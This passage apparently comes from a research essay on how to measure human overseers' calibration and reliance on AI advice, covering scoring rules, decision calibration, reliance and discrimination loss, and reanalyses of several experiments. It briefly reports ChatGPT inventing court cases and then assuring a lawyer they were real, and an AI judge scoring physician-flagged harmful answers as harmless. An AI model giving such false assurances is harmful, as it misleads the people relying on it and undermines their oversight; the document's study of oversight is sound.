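Omar and Lena act differently only at thresholds between 0.8 and 0.995, where he releases and she holds. Since 95% of the outputs are safe, releasing everything is better at thresholds below 0.95, and holding everything is better above it. Omar therefore does better than Lena between 0.8 and 0.95, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to his lead in the Brier score. He does worse between 0.95 and 0.995, which takes away 0.045², or about 0.0020, and leaves 0.0205, his whole lead. The real decision has a threshold of 0.99, which is in the narrow range where he does worse, and only a hundredth of all thresholds lie above it.

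Switching to the logarithmic score does not solve the problem. This score penalises a person by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) explains that it gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. But Omar still wins, with a score of 0.270 to Lena's 0.292, where lower is better.

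*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that no single bounded proper scoring rule is safe for every decision. In its example for the Brier score, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster who always says either 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 0.5. A gambler can bet that the event will happen, winning 0.9 if it does and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the other side of the same bet. He wins an average of 0.3 a round if he follows the forecasts, but would win 0.4 if he ignored them and always bet on the event.

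It would help more to leave out the thresholds that nobody faces. Some medical statisticians had complained that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider, and Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over a plausible range. With a range from 0.98 to 1, Lena scores better than Omar. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) similarly lets the assessor weight each threshold. Both methods require knowing roughly how bad the errors would be. A laboratory that knows this can choose a sensible range, but a researcher with only a set of credences can't.

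If the threshold is known exactly, the loss depends only on which side of it the credence falls. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this fact to assess a system from yes-or-no answers. Lena could have said 0.3 or 0.98 with the same result, since both are below 0.99. For this release decision, a researcher could ask each overseer only whether she is more than 99% sure.

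### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is still useful for decisions, because someone who acts by the threshold on calibrated probabilities does at least as well on average as she would by ignoring them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves the stronger result that if predictions are perfectly calibrated, no way of turning them into actions has a higher average payoff than acting on them as they stand. Conversely, if acting on the predictions as they stand is the best policy in every possible decision, they are perfectly calibrated.

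If an overseer is calibrated, nine in ten of the outputs to which she gives a 0.9 credence of being safe are safe. The payoff she expects from releasing them is therefore the payoff she would actually get on average, so the threshold rule picks the better action for the whole group. The same is true of the groups of outputs to which she gives other credences. If she ignored her credences, she would treat every group alike, which can't be better than choosing the best action for each.

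How much a reviewer gains depends on her discrimination, her ability to tell safe outputs from unsafe ones. Ruth has none, since she gives every output the same credence. Grace is also calibrated, but she is certain that 50 of the outputs are safe, and they all are. She gives the other 50 a credence of 0.9, and 45 of those are safe. Applying the threshold, she releases the first 50 and holds the rest, for a payoff of 50.

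Tom sorts the outputs into the same two groups as Grace but is slightly underconfident. He gives the 50 that are certainly safe a credence of 0.98 and the others 0.88. None of his credences reaches 0.99, so he holds everything and gains nothing. The table compares the five overseers, assuming each acts by the threshold.

| Overseer | Credence that an output is safe | ECE | Brier score | Outputs released | Payoff |
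|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.95 for all | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.995 for all | 0.045 | 0.0495 | 100 | −400 |
| Lena | 0.8 for all | 0.15 | 0.0700 | 0 | 0 |
| Grace | 1 for 50, 0.9 for 50 | 0 | 0.0450 | 50 | 50 |
| Tom | 0.98 for 50, 0.88 for 50 | 0.02 | 0.0454 | 0 | 0 |

Loveday and colleagues split the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination, and a term for how uncertain the outcomes were. Grace and Tom both earn a credit of 0.0025, and Tom's penalty is only 0.0004. He still loses the whole 50 points, because his slight miscalibration moves his credences across the threshold. Lena loses no points, although her penalty is more than fifty times as large as Tom's.

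Ruth is also calibrated only over all 100 outputs together. She is too doubtful about Grace's first 50 and too confident about the others. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem in medicine, where a prediction of disease risk can be calibrated for patients as a whole but wrong for those with a particular medical history. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many such groups as well as overall. An overseer who met it for both halves of Grace's outputs could not assign 0.95 to every output.

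Perfect calibration also can't be observed directly. Schervish objected that calibration concerns long-run frequencies, so it is unsuitable for comparing forecasters now. This is a serious problem at high thresholds. Releasing outputs that are safe 99.5% of the time gains an average of 0.5 per output, while releasing outputs that are safe 98.5% of the time loses an average of 0.5. Suppose an overseer gives each of 200 test outputs a 0.995 probability of being safe, when the true rate is 98.5%. If she were calibrated, we would expect one unsafe output among the 200. At the true rate, there is still about a one in five chance of finding no more than one, so a test of that size could easily pass someone whose releases would produce an average loss.

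### Measures designed for decisions

Since about 2021, computer scientists have proposed several measures that tie calibration more closely to payoffs. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced *decision calibration* for cases like a service that predicts skin diseases for many hospitals, each with different treatments and costs. Calibrating predictions over many possible diseases can take too much data to be practical, so decision calibration requires only that the predictions be reliable for a stated set of decision-makers.

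A decision-calibrated prediction comes with two guarantees for anyone in that set. She can't do better by adopting the decision rule of someone else in the set, and she can work out her average loss in advance. The second guarantee is valuable to the overseers. Ruth could calculate beforehand that she would lose 400 by releasing everything, while Omar would expect to gain 50 from the same releases. Zhao and colleagues caution that both guarantees hold only on average, not for each individual decision.

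*U-calibration*, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is for a forecaster who does not know what her audience will use the forecasts for. It measures the most that any decision-maker with bounded payoffs could lose by acting on the forecasts instead of on a single figure, the overall frequency of the event. Omar would hold everything if he acted on the overall figure of 0.95, so using his own credences in the release decision gives him a loss of 400 by this standard. Tom's loss is zero, because he holds everything whether he uses his credences or the overall figure.

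Hu and Wu apply a stricter test, which measures how much more the decision-maker would have earned if someone had first corrected each stated probability to the frequency it corresponds to. For a single decision, they call this difference the *calibration fixed decision loss*. Correcting Tom's 0.98 to 1 and his 0.88 to 0.9 gives him the same probabilities as Grace, so his loss is 50. Omar's is 400 and Lena's is 0. A laboratory would want this ranking for the release decision.

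The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the worst such loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the predictions are perfectly calibrated, and it is never more than twice the ECE. Omar's is therefore at most 0.09. Lena's is at least 0.18, because her caution causes a large loss in some decisions with a threshold just above 0.8. So Omar scores better again, even though the CDL was designed with decisions in mind. That ranking is reasonable when nobody knows the payoffs in advance, because the CDL limits the loss whatever they turn out to be, but a laboratory that knows its own payoffs should use them. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out more generally that existing calibration measures do not directly settle which of two miscalibrated predictors is more useful.

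The limit on payoffs also means that a low CDL can allow large losses. Payoffs in the release decision run from −99 to 1, a spread of 100, so they have to be divided by 100 to fit the limit. A CDL of 0.01 therefore allows an average loss of up to 1 per output in the original units. Over 100 outputs, the loss could reach 100, which is more than the 95 that perfect decisions would earn.

Recent work has mostly tried to make such measures easier to estimate. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that the CDL computed from a finite sample can be badly wrong. If someone states a slightly different probability in every case, each probability has only one outcome. The best correction in hindsight then changes every probability to 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated person appears to have a large loss. The ECE has a similar fault.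 If Ruth said 0.951 about every safe output and 0.949 about every unsafe one, her ECE would rise from 0 to 0.094, even though she could now tell them apart perfectly.

Bairaktari and colleagues' solution is, roughly, for users to round each probability to a suitable precision before acting on it. A new measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, limits what users can lose by doing so. Bairaktari and colleagues consider this a modest demand because users control their own behaviour, but it may be a larger one for a release decision with a threshold of 0.99. With an older measure that they discuss, the number of steps on the scale grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so a thousand cases would allow about ten steps. An overseer who rounded 0.995 down to 0.9 would hold the output, even if she had good reasons for confidence.

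Other recent proposals guarantee less. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) aims to give users a reliable estimate of their own payoff, so they can tell when it will be poor, but does not try to ensure that they make the best available decisions. The measure in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) limits how much a person loses by comparing stated probabilities directly with her threshold instead of correcting them first, but only for a restricted class of corrections.

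### The assumption about behaviour

All these measures assume that people act on the stated probabilities as their payoffs require. Hu and Wu call this "trust", meaning that the decision-maker treats the stated probability as the true one and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, but in Lee and See's terms it is reliance. Bairaktari and colleagues add the rounding step to this assumption, but they still specify how people should respond. The link between the Brier score and decisions depends on the same assumption. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that Schervish's result assumes thresholds are optimal for the costs, and Flores and colleagues explicitly make assumptions about the decision-maker's behaviour.

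This assumption is reasonable for the usual purpose of these measures, which is to work out what a forecast is worth to a customer who uses it well. If someone reads "80% chance of rain" and leaves the umbrella at home, the weather forecaster isn't to blame. With human oversight, however, we also want to find out what people do with their probabilities. The overseer is both the forecaster and the customer, but she may still not act on her own credence. She may give a researcher a number when asked and never think about it when deciding.

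Ruth's payoffs may also differ from the laboratory's. Suppose she gains 1 in goodwill from her colleagues for a correct release and loses only 3 in embarrassment for a wrong one. Her own threshold is then 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. With a credence of 0.95 she releases everything, as her payoffs require, and the laboratory loses 400. More calibration training would not help, because her credences are already right. The laboratory would have to change her incentives or tell her not to release anything below 0.99. This assumes she has a fixed threshold, which experiments with human overseers give reason to doubt.

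Ruth's calibration score alone doesn't predict what she will release, even if we define belief by conduct. On that definition, if she weighs outcomes by the laboratory's payoffs and still releases everything, her real credence must be above 0.99. The researcher has then measured the calibration of her answers rather than her credences, and would have to watch her make release decisions to correct the mistake.

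The score helps show how useful Grace's probabilities would be to someone who used them properly. An overseer who releases only what Grace is more than 99% sure of gains 50. If Grace instead releases everything she is at least 90% sure of, she loses 400, but her calibration and Brier score stay the same.

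## Three experiments reanalysed to separate reliance from discrimination

An overseer's credences don't fully determine what she will do, so many researchers study decisions directly. They give people questions with known answers and an AI to help, then score how they use its advice.

The simplest score is the acceptance rate, the share of all her final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction, which counts only the cases in which she first disagreed with the AI, is the reliance level under another name. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which compares how far she moved with how far away the AI's figure was:

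weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If the engineer at the bank first guesses that a fault affects 100 customers, then revises her guess to 250 after seeing the AI's estimate of 300, the weight of advice is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75.

None of these scores depends on whether the AI was right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

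relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where she changed to the right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where she kept the right answer ÷ all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. If someone decides by tossing a coin, even a biased one, the two scores add up to about 1. To score well on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

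*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why it helps to measure both RAIR and RSR. When the AI's explanations included examples, RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. These ranges are wide, but we should expect this pattern if the examples made people follow the AI more often without helping them see when it was wrong.

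Researchers have not settled on one standard for appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three views in the 22 studies they reviewed in 2026. Ten studies use the traditional view, which depends only on whether a person's final answer follows right or wrong advice, regardless of her initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues objected that she may have agreed with the AI by coincidence. If she and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and she keeps it, the traditional view counts this as over-reliance, although the advice did not change her answer. Another ten studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, measured with RAIR and RSR, which exclude such cases.

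The remaining two studies use the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023 to assess whether AI's influence on people does good or harm. Some of its labels are odd. For example, switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "beneficial over-reliance", though most people would call it taking good advice.

The results are hard to combine because the studies use so many standards. In the same review, attempts to improve people's reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Some of this disagreement may come from how reliance was measured. The studies also relied almost entirely on novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

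### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that scoring people by outcomes doesn't distinguish between two mistakes. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or she may follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Telling her how accurate the AI is might correct the overall rate, but she needs to learn where the AI fails to choose the right cases.

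They point out that the usual definition leads researchers to contradictory conclusions. People who work with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

The usual definition is also all or nothing. It doesn't distinguish between following the AI when its answer was about as likely to be right as the person's own and following it when it was almost certainly wrong. In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed that researchers grade a person's strategy, given the expected performance of the human and the AI, and not just the result. Guo and colleagues later gave this idea a mathematical form. The idea resembles Alonso's distinction between reasonable reliance and correct reliance.

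To illustrate the method, suppose Ines, another engineer at the bank, judges each software change safe or unsafe before she sees the AI reviewer's verdict. She and the AI disagree on ten changes. Six are in recent code, where the AI is right with probability 0.9, and four involve an old library, where it is right with probability 0.2. Since there are only two possible verdicts, Ines's first verdict is right whenever the AI's is wrong. A correct final verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Ines follows the AI on five of the six changes in recent code and three of the four involving the old library.

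Her reliance level is therefore 8 in 10, or 0.8.

The *rational baseline* is the best expected payoff available to someone who must either always follow the AI or always keep their own answer. The first option gives (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.62 and the second gives 0.38, so the baseline is 0.62.

The *rational benchmark* is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. She would follow the AI on the six recent changes and keep her own answer on the four old ones, so her expected payoff is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.86. Her reliance level, 0.6, is the *appropriate reliance level*. Ines's reliance level is higher, so Ines over-relies. The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 0.24, is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

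The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best payoff an ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI as often as Ines does. She would follow it on all six recent changes and, to reach Ines's total of eight, on two of the old ones. Her payoff would be (5.4 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.74.

Ines gets (5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.60. This assumes that, within each group, she doesn't pick out the changes on which the AI is right.

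The *reliance loss* is the share of the possible gain that Ines loses by following the AI at the wrong rate, or (0.86 − 0.74) ÷ 0.24 = 0.50. The *discrimination loss* is the share she loses by following it in the wrong cases at that rate, or (0.74 − 0.60) ÷ 0.24 = 0.58. The two losses add up to more than 1 because Ines does slightly worse than if she had let the AI decide everything.

Her case reproduces the contradiction that Guo and colleagues describe. Always following the AI would raise her score from 0.60 to 0.62. Yet of the four wrong verdicts we expect from her, 2.9 come from accepting wrong advice and only 1.1 from rejecting right advice. Both facts are consistent with her relying too much. She chooses which advice to reject so badly that she would do better to reject none, but she would do much better still if she rejected only the wrong advice.

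The table compares her with the ideal decision-maker, someone who always follows the AI, and Paul, who follows it on four of the recent changes and two of the old ones. The RAIR and RSR figures are expected values.

| Decision-maker | Reliance level | Payoff | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Ines | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
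| Paul | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Always follows | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even the ideal decision-maker scores below 1 on both RAIR and RSR, because the AI is sometimes wrong about recent code and sometimes right about the old library. A researcher who scored her by outcomes would judge her reliance inappropriate in 14% of cases, although nobody with the same information could have done better.

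Paul follows the AI exactly as often as he should and still does worse than Ines. He is slightly better than she is at telling the two groups of cases apart, since his RAIR and RSR add up to 1.12 and hers to 1.06. But his discrimination loss is twice as large, because someone who follows at the right rate has more to lose by choosing the wrong cases. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, even though she doesn't distinguish between cases. So discrimination loss measures lost payoff, and reading it as a measure of ability would be a mistake, especially when comparing groups of people who follow the AI at different rates.

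### Hotel reviews and law-school questions

Guo and colleagues applied their method to data from three experiments published between 2018 and 2021. The participants were mostly crowd workers recruited online for small payments. The AI systems in these experiments are long out of date, but the data on how people used advice may be less so.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. The reviews included 800 genuine ones of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and 800 that crowd workers had made up. The AI was a simple classifier that gave each word a weight and judged about 87% of the test reviews correctly. In each version of the experiment, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each. Depending on the version, they had no help, saw the influential words highlighted, or saw the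 AI's verdict, either alone, with an explanation or with a statement of the AI's accuracy.

People without help were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the AI's verdict and the statement of its accuracy, they were right 74.6% of the time. Lai and Tan rightly presented this as a large improvement, and reported that people accepted the verdicts more often when they had more information from the AI.

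Guo and colleagues found that the rational baseline, which here means always following the AI, was above the participants' performance in every condition they analysed. The baseline was also above the mis-reliant benchmark, so people who accepted so few of the AI's verdicts would have done worse than the AI alone even with perfect judgement about which to accept. They were following it too rarely. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the participants' own verdicts added almost no information. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was badly suited to testing whether people and an AI can do better together than either can alone.

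Guo and colleagues also compared participants who saw the verdict with highlighted words to those who saw it with the statement of accuracy. The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but the discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the statement. They suggest that knowing the AI's accuracy helped people tell where it was better than they were. This is hard to believe, because the statement gave the same figure, about 87%, for every review. Lai and Tan themselves found that people were more likely to accept the AI's verdicts when they saw any statement of accuracy, even one that suggested poor performance. Since the discrimination loss also depends on how often people follow the AI, the smaller loss doesn't show that participants had learned to tell its good verdicts from its bad ones.

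Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They had noticed that in earlier studies, explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was more accurate still. The experiment had 1,626 participants across three tasks. Two tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and of books were favourable. The third, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, used questions from the law-school admission test, each with four possible answers and one correct one. Participants saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with an explanation of that answer, with explanations of its two most likely answers, or with one or two explanations depending on how confident the AI was.

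In every condition, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations gave no detectable improvement over showing only the AI's confidence. They tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues attributed this to over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but they found that this reduced performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark in every condition, and nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. If they are right, warning participants to trust the AI less would have helped little, even if it had brought their reliance to exactly the right level, because participants needed a way to tell which answers to accept. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that indicate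 when the AI tends to be right rather than how it reached its answer.

This result depends on a benchmark that is difficult to estimate. In the invented example, we could stipulate that the AI is right with probability 0.9 or 0.2. With real texts and questions, there are too few repetitions to estimate such probabilities. For their main results, Guo and colleagues therefore treated the frequencies in the recorded data as the true probabilities, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answer is correct. For Ines's ten changes, this would raise the benchmark from 0.86 to 1. Nobody could meet this standard, and it brings back some of the scoring by outcomes that the framework was meant to replace. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second method, which groups similar cases and so gives the ideal decision-maker less information. Discrimination loss was still the main source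 of loss for the law-school questions, which makes the finding more credible.

Over-reliance may also have done so little harm because the questions had four options. When a person and an AI give different answers to such a question, both can be wrong, and then it makes no difference whose answer she chooses. When an engineer must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" and disagrees with the AI, one of them is right, so the choice always matters. The bank therefore shouldn't assume that following its reviewer too often would be equally harmless.

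*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, gives some support to the main conclusion. Adding explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no evidence that explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise such a score.

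### Predicting re-arrest

Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton published the last of the three experiments in 2021, in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. Participants read a defendant's profile, with demographic details, the current charge and any criminal history. They estimated the probability that the defendant would be arrested again, and also predicted yes or no whether they would be. One group saw the AI's recommendation alongside the profile. The other group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answers.

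This experiment is the most relevant of the three to the relation between belief and conduct, because it recorded a probability and a choice from the same person about the same case. Fogliato and colleagues found that the probabilities did not map uniformly onto the yes-or-no predictions, and Guo and colleagues say that no deterministic rule describes the connection. A participant who put the chance of re-arrest at 60% could therefore have predicted either outcome.

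This is some evidence against the assumption that people act on their credences by a fixed threshold, which is needed to link the Brier score to decisions. It isn't decisive, because the pooled answers would also look irregular if each person had a firm threshold but those thresholds differed, with some participants saying yes above 40% and others only above 70%. Participants also gave probabilities about the defendant and weren't asked how likely the AI was to be right. Other experiments have elicited beliefs about the AI itself.

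*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges also do not follow a consistent risk threshold, and that stricter judges do not give priority to high-risk defendants. How often judges are severe is therefore separate from how well they discriminate between high-risk and low-risk defendants, with or without an AI.

Guo and colleagues conclude that people are better at stating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. They score both with the same formula, 1 − (a − θ)², where a is the answer and θ is 1 if the person was re-arrested and 0 if not. This formula favours probabilities, because someone who says 50% every time scores 0.75, and someone who predicts yes or no has to be right three times in four to match that. A higher score on the probability task is therefore weak evidence that people are better at it.

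Their other comparison is more informative. Participants with the AI's help did better than people alone when they stated probabilities, but only about as well when they predicted yes or no. The advice apparently improved their beliefs about defendants but not their conclusions. This could happen even if everyone used a fixed threshold, because a better probability changes a prediction only if it crosses the threshold.

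The reanalysis is also relevant to whether people should give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy or in either type of error between people who answered first and those who did not. Guo and colleagues report a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss for the group that answered first. This would mean answering first helps people follow the AI at a better rate, but not in better cases. However, in their appendix, which repeats the analysis with the second method, the other group appears to have the lower reliance loss. Basing a procedure for overseers on this result would be unwise until someone resolves the discrepancy.

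### When beliefs are unknown and there is no first answer

The decomposition is based on a model in which a person sees the AI's advice, estimates how likely it is to be right, and then decides whether to follow it. But the calculation uses only what she did. If Ines followed the AI on three of the four changes to the old library, she may have thought the AI was reliable there, or she may have had little confidence in her own verdicts. Guo and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that their method does not separate them.

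Another possibility matters more for oversight. Ines may have known that the AI was bad at the old library and followed it anyway because those changes came up late on a Friday. Her discrimination loss would be the same in either case. A course on the AI's weaknesses would help her if her beliefs were wrong, but not if she followed the AI because of the timing. Similarly, an overseer may have a high reliance loss because she overestimates the AI, or because her own payoffs differ from her employer's, as Ruth's did in the release decision. To find out which, researchers have to ask her what she believes as well as watch what she does.

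The method also needs the person's own answer, which neither of the first two reanalyses seems to have had in the strict sense. Lai and Tan's participants each saw only one version of the task, so those who saw the AI's verdict never gave a separate first answer. In their formal account of both experiments, Guo and colleagues draw the human answer from the distribution of people's answers to the same item. So they apparently measured reliance against what people in general would have said.

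The problem is worse when an overseer isn't competent to judge the work she oversees. An experimenter can force her to answer first, but if she has no idea whether a proof or a large program is correct, her answer is a guess. An ideal decision-maker would then always follow the AI, unless the AI does worse than chance in some cases. The benchmark therefore equals the baseline, and the possible gain, by which the losses are divided, is zero. Lai and Tan's experiment came close to this, since its participants were right about half the time.

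One remedy would be to replace her first answer with what she would do without advice. In the release decision from the previous section, she would hold every output, which gives the baseline of 0. Releasing only the 50 outputs that were certainly safe gives the benchmark of 50. Suppose an overseer releases 25 of those and 25 of the others, which were each safe with probability 0.9. She releases the right number, so her reliance loss is zero. But she gains 25 from the first group and expects to lose 225 from the second, for an expected payoff of −200. This is 250 below the benchmark, so her discrimination loss is 250 ÷ 50, or five times the possible gain over the baseline.

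This version takes the stakes into account and doesn't depend on knowing her private opinion of the work. It still requires someone to know which outputs were really safe, which is possible in a test with prepared cases but much harder in the situations where people want scalable oversight.

### Whether the overseer had good grounds

Suppose Hugo has just joined Ines's team and nobody has told him that the AI is bad at the old library. He knows only that when he and the AI disagree, the AI is right 62% of the time. His best option is to follow it on all ten changes, yet Guo and colleagues' method gives him a reliance loss of 1, because it compares him with someone who knows how often the AI is right about each kind of change. Conversely, if the software happened to display recent changes in green, and a colleague accepted the AI's verdict on those because she found the colour reassuring,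 she would match the ideal decision-maker exactly.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that behavioural measures in general show whether people's reliance corresponds to the AI's correctness, but not what that reliance is based on. A user may accept a correct answer because she examined the evidence, or because the interface encouraged her to. They argue that we should also ask whether reliance was *warranted*, meaning that this user had adequate grounds to rely on this output at the time.

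In their terms, a user's deference is uninformed when accepting is the easiest thing to do, informed when it rests on reliable signals that she can interpret, and misinformed when misleading signals make it look justified. They consider misinformed deference especially damaging because it can affect people who are paying attention. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it told him that they were. Specialised legal research tools sometimes cite real cases for claims that those cases don't support. In tests of three such tools, between 17% and 33% of queries produced a made-up source or a misused one. A lawyer who confirmed that a misused case existed might well have thought that she had checked the citation.

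Slowing overseers down would not help much here, because those who pause to inspect a misleading citation or a badly calibrated confidence score may only become more confident in a wrong answer. Karnatak and colleagues recommend directing overseers to better evidence, such as whether independent sources agree.

In one of their examples, an AI judges other AIs, as the bank's reviewer does. A language model in a medical benchmark scored answers for the harm of withholding help that a patient needed. It gave a harm score of zero to 73% of the answers that a physician had rated as harmful. Developers who relied on those scores would have approved systems that left patients without advice, and would have seen nothing in the scores to make them doubt that decision.

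The objection is sound, but Karnatak and colleagues' own account of warrant may demand too much. They count reliance as warranted only if the AI system communicates its limits, lets users inspect and contest its outputs, and treats users and affected communities as credible sources of knowledge. But suppose the bank has checked by hand 2,000 of the reviewer's verdicts on small changes and found three mistakes. That record alone gives an engineer who knows it excellent grounds for accepting the next such verdict, even if the reviewer never expresses uncertainty and can't explain itself.

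Karnatak and colleagues present their framework as a set of principles, without a scoring method. Researchers could develop part of one by recording what people looked at before deciding. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, for example, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. An experimenter could also plant some wrong advice that the available evidence contradicts and some that participants have no way to detect. The experimenter would then count accepting a detectable error against the participant and treat accepting an undetectable one as bad luck.

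## Experiments that recorded both what people believed and what they did

We can't tell from Ines's choices alone whether she misjudged the AI reviewer, so some researchers have recorded people's beliefs as well as their decisions. Their experiments are easy to misread because "confidence" can mean three things, each of which can be well or badly calibrated.

Suppose the bank's reviewer displays "safe, 90% confident". That figure is the *AI's confidence*. The engineer's *confidence in the AI* is her own credence that the verdict is right, which may be only 0.7 if she has seen that the reviewer's figures are often too high. Her *confidence in the final answer* is her credence that her own final answer is correct. This should also be 0.7 if she adopts the verdict, but 0.3 if she answers "unsafe" as a precaution.

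### Belief and delegation across three tasks

The best evidence that belief guides reliance comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In this study, 240 American adults recruited online each did three ten-question tasks, in varying order, with the same simulated AI. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel planning questions and 90% of the picture questions.

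Before each question, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get it right and how confident they were of doing the task correctly themselves. They then either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, apparently without seeing its answer first. Afterwards they saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

People delegated more when they thought the AI was more likely to be right. In the main statistical model, each extra ten points of stated belief raised the odds of delegating by about 20%. For someone with a 30% chance of delegating, a belief 30 points higher would raise that chance to about 43%.

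When Biswas and colleagues analysed both ratings together, belief in the AI increased delegation and self-confidence reduced it, with coefficients of similar size (1.92 and −1.54). This is roughly what a decision theorist would predict. If a correct answer is worth the same whoever gives it, people should delegate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are, so the two ratings should have equal and opposite effects. Biswas and colleagues conclude that belief in the AI was the stronger influence, but the difference in size between the coefficients is small compared with the uncertainty in each.

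Belief helps predict reliance when researchers ask for it as a probability shortly before the choice. This is evidence against the view that overseers' beliefs are irrelevant to what they do.

After each success or failure, participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. They also carried expectations from one task to the next. A participant who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than another's tended to start the next task about 3 points higher. Once the analysis included that closing belief, the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task made no detectable difference to the starting belief in the next. An engineer who is impressed by how well an AI summarises documents might similarly expect too much of its verdicts on code.

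Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict, because success at one task is often some evidence of competence at another. In an appendix, they compare each participant only with herself, and the carry-over nearly disappears, so part of it may reflect that some people give high ratings to everything. But this kind of comparison tends to underestimate carry-over when participants move between tasks only a few times, and here each participant moved only twice.

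They also say that participants delegated according to their beliefs rather than the AI's actual performance, which may be too strong. At the same stated belief, people delegated much more on the picture questions than on the grammar questions. In the main model, this difference was as large as the effect of about 65 points of stated belief. The AI's accuracy may not explain the difference, because each task had only one level of accuracy and people may have felt more able to judge grammar themselves. Still, something the belief ratings did not capture had a large effect on delegation. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation also delegated more at the same stated belief.

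Unlike the participants in this experiment, an overseer usually sees the output before she approves it and rarely learns straight away whether it was right.

### Labels that say how sure the AI is

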